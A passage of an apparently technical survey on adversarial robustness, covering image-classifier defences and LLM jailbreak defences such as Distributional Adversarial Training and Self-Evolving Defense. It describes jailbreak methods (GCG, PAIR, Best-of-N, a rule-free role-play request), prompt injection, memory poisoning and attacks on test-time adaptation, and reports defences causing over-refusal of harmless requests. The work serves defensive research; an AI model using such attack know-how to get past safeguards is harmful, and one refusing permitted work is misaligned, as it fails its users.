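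Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, because the developer has no data from the test distribution. They add that every such method assumes some relation between the training and test domains that nobody can check in advance. This is a serious problem for a developer facing attackers, who can look for a case where the assumption fails.

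Training on varied ordinary data is also no substitute for training on attacks. Zou and Liu trained networks with V-REx on five domain-generalisation datasets without adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, the networks' average accuracy was 1.4%, the same as after ordinary training.

### Treating each attack as a domain

Ibrahim and colleagues applied V-REx to attacks because attackers may shift their attack distribution towards a model's weaknesses. They treated each attack as a domain, since their classifier could often identify which attack had altered an image. They had reasons to expect V-REx to fail, including the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Another reason was that domains normally stay the same during training, whereas attacks change with every update to the model.

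They began with the avg strategy, which minimises the average loss over unaltered images and images altered by L∞ PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Once accuracy on these stopped improving much, they added the variance penalty with β = 10. They decided when to stop training using only the training attacks, so the unseen attacks did not influence that choice.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST for a network with three fully connected layers.

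| Attack | Used in training? | Avg | Avg with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| L∞ PGD | Yes | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| DeepFool | Yes | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| Stronger Carlini–Wagner | No | 23.2% | 42.1% |
| Stronger DeepFool | No | 7.1% | 64.8% |
| AutoAttack (L∞) | No | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| L1 PGD | No | 90.3% | 72.6% |
| L2 PGD | No | 53.6% | 44.0% |
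| Worst attack for each image | – | 3.4% | 25.9% |

When the attacker could choose only from the attacks used in training, the penalty made almost no difference (63.4% against 63.2%). Nearly all of the improvement from 3.4% to 25.9% therefore came from unseen attacks, mainly stronger settings of the attacks used in training. L1 and L2 PGD were also unseen, but the penalty lowered accuracy under them by 18 and 10 points. It still helps against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack, because L1 and L2 PGD had done less damage to begin with.

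On CIFAR-10, Ibrahim and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard network, and tuned each defence separately. They also tried the penalty on a network first trained with MSD, the method of Maini and colleagues that picks the worst norm at every step. In the table, "all attacks" and "new to every model" refer to norm-limited attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, and the attacker chooses which attack to use on each image. The last two columns show separate tests with attacks that shift pixels slightly or change an image's colours.

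| Training | Unaltered | All attacks | New to every model | Shifted pixels | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ PGD only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 50.5% |
| Avg | 80.0% | 14.2% | 16.9% | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| Avg with penalty | 76.8% | 23.5% | 27.9% | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 16.5% | 27.4% | 17.6% | 56.0% |
| MSD with penalty | 77.4% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 22.7% | 58.2% |

The main result is the rise from 16.9% for plain L∞ PGD training, the best existing method, to 23.5% for the network with the penalty. Part of this rise comes from the penalty network having trained on Carlini–Wagner, the most damaging attack on the PGD-trained network. On attacks that no model had trained on, the PGD-trained network did slightly better, with 28.9% compared to 27.9% for the penalty network.

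The last two columns are better evidence that the penalty helps with unfamiliar attacks, because nothing in training closely resembled the attacks they cover. The penalty raised the avg network's accuracy by 28 points for shifted pixels and 39 points for changed colours.

The penalty lowered accuracy by nine points on unaltered MNIST digits and by about three on CIFAR-10. Training on the attacks used with the avg strategy also took about eight times as much computation on CIFAR-10 as training on PGD in three norms.

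The figures for all attacks again leave out the one "overtuned" attack per dataset that was too strong for every model. On CIFAR-10, this was the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, under which the best network was 5.3% accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people can't always see the changes these attacks make, so a developer can't dismiss them as unrealistic. They also state that their results guarantee nothing about attacks outside the evaluation.

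### From a known threat to a stronger one

REx needs several attacks to compare, but in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when robustness to a single known threat model (the source, S) carries over to a stronger, unknown one (the target, T). The target allows every change the source allows, and more.

Their analysis divides a network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

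V(h, T) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

Here T(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the target allows. The bound is

risk under T ≤ risk under S + ρσ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. To see why it holds, take the most damaging version of an image under S and the most damaging version under T. Both are in T(x), so on average their features differ by at most V(h, T), and their losses by at most ρσ times that.

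The developer doesn't know T and so can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function s exists, with

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every feature extractor the developer might train. The function must be increasing and must approach zero as the source variation does. If it exists, a developer can tighten the bound by reducing variation under the known threat, without knowing s or T.

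For a linear feature extractor, doubling an L∞ budget exactly doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v is an expansion function. Dai and colleagues proved that linear expansion functions also exist between different norms, provided there is a limit to how much more the extractor stretches some directions than others. If the source allows no changes at all, the source variation is zero whatever the target variation is, so in general no expansion function exists.

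They had no proof for neural networks, so they measured variation in 315 saved CIFAR-10 models for each source and found the lowest straight line through zero that lay above all the points:

- From an L∞ budget of 8/255 to one of 16/255, the slope was 1.72.
- From an L∞ budget of 8/255 to a target that adds L2 changes of up to 0.5, it was 1.00.
- From an L2 budget of 0.5 to a target that adds L∞ changes of up to 8/255, it was 16.12.

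Models that varied little under L∞ changes therefore also had limited variation under these L2 changes, but the limit in the other direction was about sixteen times looser. These lines describe only the models that Dai and colleagues measured, so another network could lie above them.

### Reducing variation during training

The resulting method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

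min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ]

PGD can estimate the second maximum by perturbing two copies of an image together to drive their features apart. In the main experiments, h was the whole network, so the penalty applied to its final scores. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker could always use the source attack as well as the one named.

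| Attack | No penalty | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 (source) | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| L∞, 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| L2, 1.0 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Shifted pixels | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All of these and changed colours | 2.5% | 12.6% |

Accuracy against the combined attacks rose fivefold but was still low, and the network lost ten points of accuracy on ordinary images. Some loss is to be expected, because the penalty pushes the network toward giving every image the same answer, which would eliminate variation. The trade-off was better on ImageNette, a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes, where a penalty of λ = 0.1 raised accuracy under the combined attacks from 25.7% to 31.8% and lowered it on ordinary images from 80.6% to 78.0%. The penalty also slows training.

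Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be very loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unseen attack. The experiments support low variation as a training goal, but a developer can't tell from them how much risk remains.

A developer could instead train against a broader set of attacks. Perceptual adversarial training allows any change that stays within a limit on a learned measure of how different two images look. With a limit of 0.5, Dai and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy under a combination of L∞, L2, pixel-shifting and colour attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. With a limit of 1, the penalty raised it only from 27.8% to 28.8%. But when Ibrahim and colleagues trained a smaller network this way and ran their own set of attacks, it was only 3.8% accurate, so even a threat model based on human perception can leave out attacks that people barely notice.

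### Language models and the prompts that training misses

Language models make the problem more obvious because an attacker can write almost anything. A model may refuse a complicated string found by an automated search, yet comply when someone translates or rewords the same request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two sources of error in adversarial training:

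- Poor coverage: the training prompts represent only a small part of the natural prompts that could lead to a harmful answer.
- Weak search: for a given training prompt, the training attack fails to find the most damaging change nearby.

They argue that earlier methods concentrated on search and neglected coverage. Their own method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both.

To improve coverage, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues generated prompts from harmful answers. Most language models produce text from left to right and only learn which answers follow a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can generate prompts that fit a given answer. They generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour in a standard training set and kept the 16 that worked best, 1,600 in total.

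To improve the search near each prompt, they perturb its embeddings and train the model to refuse anyway, as CAT does. In outline, the objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼G [ max over η of L(θ, x + η, y) ] + a penalty for changing ordinary answers

where y is a harmful answer, x is a prompt that the generator G produces for it, and η is the change to the embeddings.

### What the bound for generated prompts assumes

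Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues compare two risks. One uses the true distribution of prompts that go with harmful answers, and the other uses the generator's prompts. Both take the worst perturbation near each prompt. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

| true risk − generator's risk | ≤ 2Mτ

The generator's infidelity, τ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the true distribution give to any set of prompts, computed for each harmful answer and then averaged over answers. When M is 1 and τ is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. If the generator misses half of the true distribution, τ is at least 0.5, so the bound is at least 1.

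Nobody has measured τ for real prompts, because that would require knowing their true distribution. The bound also applies to the generator's full output, whereas the training set contains only the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour. Selecting these prompts probably makes them more useful for training, but their distribution then differs from the one in the theorem.

### Results on two language models

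Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues trained two older models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. They compared DAT with CAT, MixAT, and two methods that work on a model's internal activations, latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 for four of the five attacks. GCG uses gradients to search for a string, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and Best-of-N tries many random variations. The diffusion attack generates prompts the same way DAT generates its training data. "Any attack" also counts the fifth attack, repeated sampling of the plain request.

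| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

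On Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT.

Most of DAT's advantage comes from the diffusion attack, the only attack here that resembles its training data. MixAT did better than DAT against GCG and PAIR on Llama 3. The test behaviours came from a different collection than the training behaviours, so DAT had learned something more general than a list of prompts. But the diffusion attack was a new kind of attack only for the other methods. The tests also left out plain translation, one of the failures that motivated the work.

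DAT needs both the generated prompts and the search near each prompt. In the row for generated prompts only, random variations succeeded for 88% of behaviours. The diffusion attack succeeded just as often against CAT, which has the search but not the generated prompts. The choice of prompts also mattered. In a separate comparison, the diffusion attack succeeded 22% of the time after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 61% after training on the 16 least effective, and 54% after training on only one effective prompt per behaviour.

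DAT made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Compliance with these requests fell from 66% to 46% for Llama 3 and from 75% to 46% for Qwen2.5. CAT had the same effect on Llama 3 but a smaller one on Qwen2.5, which still complied with 54%.

### A broader average

DAT's objective takes a maximum over changes to each prompt's embeddings but an average over the prompts themselves, so despite its name, DAT is not distributionally robust optimisation. It replaces a narrow training distribution with a broader one and then, like the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, assumes that the starting inputs come from that distribution.

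An attacker can instead find a prompt that works and keep sending it, as Goodfellow's attacker did with a misclassified image. A DRO version would also maximise over ways of reweighting the prompts, for instance within a KL radius, as WARDEN does with its training requests. That would protect better against attackers who concentrate on the generator's most damaging prompts, but reweighting couldn't add a prompt that the generator never produces.

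## Changing or randomising the model after deployment

All the defences so far were built for a model that stays the same while people attack it. An owner can instead randomise or change the model in several ways. A random rule draws a model or some noise for each input, always with the same probabilities. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to each batch of inputs before making predictions. Updating changes the defence after someone has observed an attack, which can make that attack useless.

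### Mixing classifiers

In the earlier game with two models and two attacks, secretly choosing a model at random lowered the error rate the defender could guarantee from 0.5 to 0.35. Von Neumann's theorem covers such finite games, but there are infinitely many possible classifiers and perturbations. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies the infinite game. The attacker may move every input by up to ε but incurs a small penalty based on either the share of inputs moved or the average distance.

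They proved that this game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. The best attack moves inputs of one class out of the strip next to the classifier's boundary. The strip then contains mostly the other class, so the defender should relabel it, and after that the attack is no longer the best one. Adversarial training against any one attack therefore always leaves a different attack that works better. (The penalty matters here. An attacker who moves inputs even when it achieves nothing can produce a trivial equilibrium.)

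Pinot and colleagues then showed that a mixture can beat any single classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, trains a second classifier on the attacked data, and picks between the two at random for each input. In their illustration, an attacker can break eight points under the original classifier and seven after adversarial training. Under an even mixture, two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points.

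### What equilibrium exists

Whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise remained open until Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, settled it for an attacker with a pointwise budget and no penalty. Let μ be a probability distribution over classifiers, and let 𝒰 contain every distribution that the attacker can reach by moving each input at most ε, at random if they like. This is the order-∞ Wasserstein set. Then

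min over μ of [ max over Q in 𝒰 of risk(μ, Q) ] = max over Q in 𝒰 of [ min over μ of risk(μ, Q) ]

so moving first costs the defender nothing. The theorem requires the loss to have an upper limit and, wherever it jumps as the input changes, to take the higher value at the jump. The error rate qualifies if the network's output is continuous and a tie counts as a mistake. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't, because it has no upper limit.

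The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimum without reaching it. The general result is therefore an approximate equilibrium. The equilibrium is exact if the defender randomises over a finite list of classifiers.

A small example from the paper shows the equilibrium at work. Half the inputs are at 0 with the label "minus", a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with the label "plus", and the attacker may move each by up to 1. One classifier answers "plus" to the left of −0.5, and the other answers "plus" to the right of 0.5. Used alone, either gets everything wrong under attack. If the defender tosses a coin for each input, the attacker can still break every "plus" by moving it to 0, but has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0. The error rate falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An attacker who tosses a coin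 too can hold it at 0.75 whatever the defender does with these two classifiers. (A third classifier that always answered "minus" would have an error rate of only 0.5, so the equilibrium depends on which classifiers the defender has.)

Meunier and colleagues note that randomising doesn't always help, since a single classifier can be optimal if the classes are far enough apart. The best mixture can also be hard to find, because computing the worst attack is usually NP-hard. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures of standard networks improved robust accuracy by more than one percentage point over a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

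Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain, from 42% to 55% under PGD, but later tests didn't support it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) used an attack designed for mixtures to test models trained by the same method. One mixture was 61.1% accurate under the older adaptive PGD attack but 40.7% accurate under the new one, about 5 points worse than a single adversarially trained network. Pinot and colleagues' attack had already averaged exactly over both classifiers, so even an attack that accounts for the randomness can make a mixture look much more robust than it is if the attack searches poorly.

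### Repeated queries

The equilibrium limits the expected error rate for each input sent. An attacker who needs only one success cares about the chance of at least one error in many tries. If a random model classifies a particular image correctly with probability p, and each draw is independent, the chance that it is still correct after N tries is

p^N

Suppose a fixed model always gets 90% of images right and always gets the rest wrong, while a random model has a 90% chance of getting any given image right on each try. Both are 90% accurate on a single try. But if an attacker tries each image 22 times, the fixed model makes no mistakes on 90% of images, compared with about 10% for the random model.

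In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how repeated tries help an attacker against randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. The attacker only had to resubmit the same image. As the number of tries grew, the fixed version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed level, while the random version's fell below it, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used.

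More skilled attackers can average out the randomness with repeated queries. Someone who sends one image 100 times and counts the wrong answers can estimate its error probability to within about five percentage points, then alter the image and keep the changes that raise the count. A white-box attacker can instead average the gradient over many simulated draws. The average is a fixed function of the input, so attacks that work on fixed models also work on it. One defence applied random transformations to each image, and an attack defeated it by applying the same transformations while searching for changes that would fool the model.

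Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness contributes to the defences that use it. For two of the three defences they tested, fixing the noise made almost no difference to robustness. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Alternating between three patterns was enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, but the 21-point drop with one fixed pattern is an exception to their general claim that removing randomness does not weaken a defence.

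Random rules still help where attackers can't retry, as with the intruder at a guarded door. Where they can retry, the owner needs a model that changes over time, as Goodfellow called for in 2019. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that answers queries from a pool of models and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries. The system makes new models by randomly changing the parameters of one base model and retraining each copy on transformed data. It also adversarially trains some of the copies. An attack that worked on the old pool may fail on the next. But every pool comes from the same base model and procedure, so an attacker who knows the procedure can build their own pools and look for attacks that work on most of them. The owner also can't replace pools faster than they can train new ones.

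### Adapting to each batch

Test-time adaptation changes the model much more often. Many image networks contain layers that subtract an average from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation, both computed during training. If all of today's photographs show snow, these statistics no longer fit the inputs. The simplest form of adaptation recomputes the statistics from the current batch of photographs. Other forms also take a small training step on that batch, without using labels. Both kinds usually improve accuracy on photographs with snow, noise or blur.

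The network's prediction for one photograph now depends on the others in the batch, some of which may come from an attacker. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this to make a network misclassify a photograph that the attacker had not altered. They put malicious images in a batch of 200 and adjusted them with a form of PGD until the recomputed statistics pushed the target photograph towards a label the attacker chose. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) succeeded 93–99% of the time across six adaptation methods. When the aim was to cause errors on all the other photographs in the batch, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on them from 43–48% to 70–79% for three of the methods.

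In the main experiments, the attacker knew a lot, including the model's parameters and the other images in the batch. In one test where the attacker couldn't see those images, attacks on the simplest adaptation method with five malicious images succeeded 64% of the time instead of 92%, but attacks with ten still succeeded every time. Blending the batch's statistics with those from training, and using only the training statistics in the last layers, roughly halved the success rate for an ordinary network and kept most of the benefit of adapting. Wu and colleagues say this doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can add more images.

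A perturbation budget on the target photograph can't describe this attack, because the attacker leaves that photograph unchanged. The attacker's input is effectively the whole batch. Other researchers had proposed similar adaptation as a defence against ordinary perturbations, but Wu and colleagues report that it improved robustness only slightly in later tests.

### Self-Evolving Defense

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, update a language model's instructions and leave its parameters alone. Their system, published in September, keeps a library of written security policies. Each policy describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. For every task, the system goes through the following loop:

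1. Find up to three policies whose text best matches the request, and add them to the model's instructions along with the more general policies they belong to.
2. Let the model finish the task.
3. Have a judge, which is also a language model, read the complete record and decide whether the model did something harmful.
4. If it did, store what happened and write new policies that would have prevented it.
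5. Merge duplicates and group related policies under a more general one.

One policy came from a jailbreak in which the attacker asked the model to play a version of itself without any rules. Under this policy, the model should refuse the role but still help with any harmless task in the request.

Le and colleagues tested three open-weight models on HarmBench with two adaptive jailbreak attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo accumulates strategies over time, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and carry out a conversation over many turns. Both revise their prompts in response to the defended model's answers. The table compares the system with the best of four fixed defences in each case.

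| Model | Attack | No defence | Best fixed defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

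The gain is large on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but mostly small on the other two models, which were already harder to attack. In two of the six rows, the best fixed defence comes within two points.

Attacks that didn't adapt succeeded least often against the system on six of eight measures. It cut the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49% to 0.4%, compared with 3.7% for the best fixed defence. It did less well when the user was the attacker. On simulated office workflows, malicious users of DeepSeek-V4-Flash still succeeded 31% of the time, down from 83%.

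### How much of the gain comes from updating

The system starts each benchmark with an empty library, so it has no policies in place for the earliest attacks. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on ten, mostly early in the run, compared with 98 without a defence.

Le and colleagues also tested how much continued updating adds by freezing the library after the first 100 requests. Against GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% when the library kept growing. So about ten points of the improvement came from the early policies and four from later updates. An owner who collected attacks before release, wrote the policies and then kept them fixed would therefore get much of the benefit.

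The attackers could only send queries, and AutoDAN-Turbo had a budget of 50 for each request. Some of Nasr and colleagues' searches needed more than that, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better here. The few AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks that succeeded took a median of 11.5 rounds, up from 3 without a defence, which suggests that the budget mattered. Le and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could read the policies.

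The system also depends on its judge. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the system learns nothing from that answer and the same attack keeps working. In these experiments, the judge was a separate call to the model under attack. GuardAgent, one of the fixed defences, also used that model to check actions, yet it let AutoDAN-Turbo through 87.8% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model's ability to judge therefore doesn't explain the result by itself. Le and colleagues leave open how much a better judge would help.

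A judge can also mistake harmless tasks for harmful ones. In one benchmark, it did this with some tasks whose steps look bad in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a site on the dark web. The resulting policies then blocked similar harmless tasks. The model's score on the benchmark's harmless tasks fell from 66.9% with no policies to 64.7% with a frozen policy library and 63.1% with one that kept updating.

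### Working out who is attacking

Self-Evolving Defense learns from attacks one at a time. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, try to infer the attacker behind them, described by what they believe about the model, what changes they can make and what they want. The method searches for the attacker whose best attacks would be closest to the observed ones:

min over attackers of Σᵢ ‖ observed changeᵢ − that attacker's best changeᵢ ‖

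More than one explanation usually fits an attack. A loan applicant who overstates their income by $2,000 may want only a slightly better score, or may want the best possible score but fear that the bank would notice a bigger lie. Choi and colleagues proved that, for any attack on a linear model, one can fix any two of the three characteristics and find a value of the third that explains the attack.

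Even a wrong explanation of the attacker's behaviour may be good enough for defence. Models trained against the inferred attacker achieved about 90–100% of the improvement that knowing the real attacker would have brought. But these were simple models, such as linear and logistic regression, and the method assumed that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem and has the original version of each altered input, which defenders rarely have. The inferred attacker also describes past behaviour, so it may stop being accurate once the defence changes and the attacker responds.

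### Adjusting a mix of models

An owner who has seen only a few examples of a new attack may not have enough to retrain on. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, reduce the problem to choosing a few numbers. They train one network against L∞ attacks, briefly retrain copies of it against L2 and L1 attacks, and then average the parameters:

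θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

The weights in the average add up to one, and some can be negative. Changing them shifts robustness from one attack to another without any training. Unlike a random mixture of classifiers, the average is a single network that always gives the same answer to the same image.

The convenience reduces robustness somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the best average was 42.0% accurate when the attacker could choose among the three norms for each image, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three with the max strategy. Croce and colleagues also chose weights using a small number of images from a new distribution, but they did so for natural shifts, using variants of ImageNet. Unlike a natural shift, an attacker could respond to the new weights.

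### Manipulation, outdated tests and forgetting

If an owner updates a model in response to its inputs, the people who send those inputs gain some control over it. Wu and colleagues showed this for batches of images. With a written library, an attacker might provoke failures that look like ordinary work, causing the new policies to block legitimate users. Le and colleagues cite attacks that plant false experiences in an agent's memory and keep influencing it in later sessions, but they didn't test such attacks on their own system.

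Updates also make test results go out of date. A certificate or a robust accuracy figure applies only to particular parameters and instructions. The 7.8% success rate for X-Teaming on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an average over a defence that changed during the test, and it may not be the rate for any single version of the library. An owner who wants a current figure has to repeat the tests after each update. This includes the tests on harmless inputs, because an update can cause false alarms, as happened when Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained the pop-up detector.

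Finally, a model can lose its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. When Croce and colleagues retrained their L∞ network against L1 attacks, it became more robust to L1 and less robust to L∞. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer benefited from the same weakness whenever the filter relearned. Keeping the old networks, as in an averaged model, lets the owner restore the earlier balance. A policy library also keeps old rules but adds only a few to each request, so an old rule helps only if the search finds it. Le and colleagues didn't measure how often old attacks come back.

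### The delay before an update

Even a good update comes too late for the attacks that prompted it. The following timeline is invented:

- Day 0: an attacker finds an attack that works and starts using it.
- Day 3: the owner notices.
- Day 7: the owner deploys an update that stops it.
- Day 10: the attacker finds another attack, and the cycle starts again.

The attacker has a working attack on seven days out of every ten. In general, if the owner takes T days to respond and the attacker then needs S days to find something new,

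share of time with a working attack = T / (T + S)

| Owner's delay T | Attacker's search S | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 70% |
| 1 day | 3 days | 25% |
| 7 days | 21 days | 25% |
| 7 days | 0 days | 100% |

Responding seven times as fast helps exactly as much here as making the attacker search seven times as long. Training against a wide range of attacks therefore has a second purpose. It makes the model harder to break, which increases S even if the model can't stop every attack.

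The last row describes an attacker who looks for the next attack while the current one still works, or who returns to an earlier one that the model no longer resists. No update schedule helps against such an attacker unless the owner can fix weaknesses before anyone uses them. T can also be far longer than planned. Self-Evolving Defense can write a policy soon after a failure, but only if the judge detects the failure.

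Shortening T is risky because a careful owner spends most of that time checking that an attack is real and that the fix doesn't break anything else. Test-time adaptation skips those checks and responds within a single batch, which allowed Wu and colleagues to steer it with ten images.
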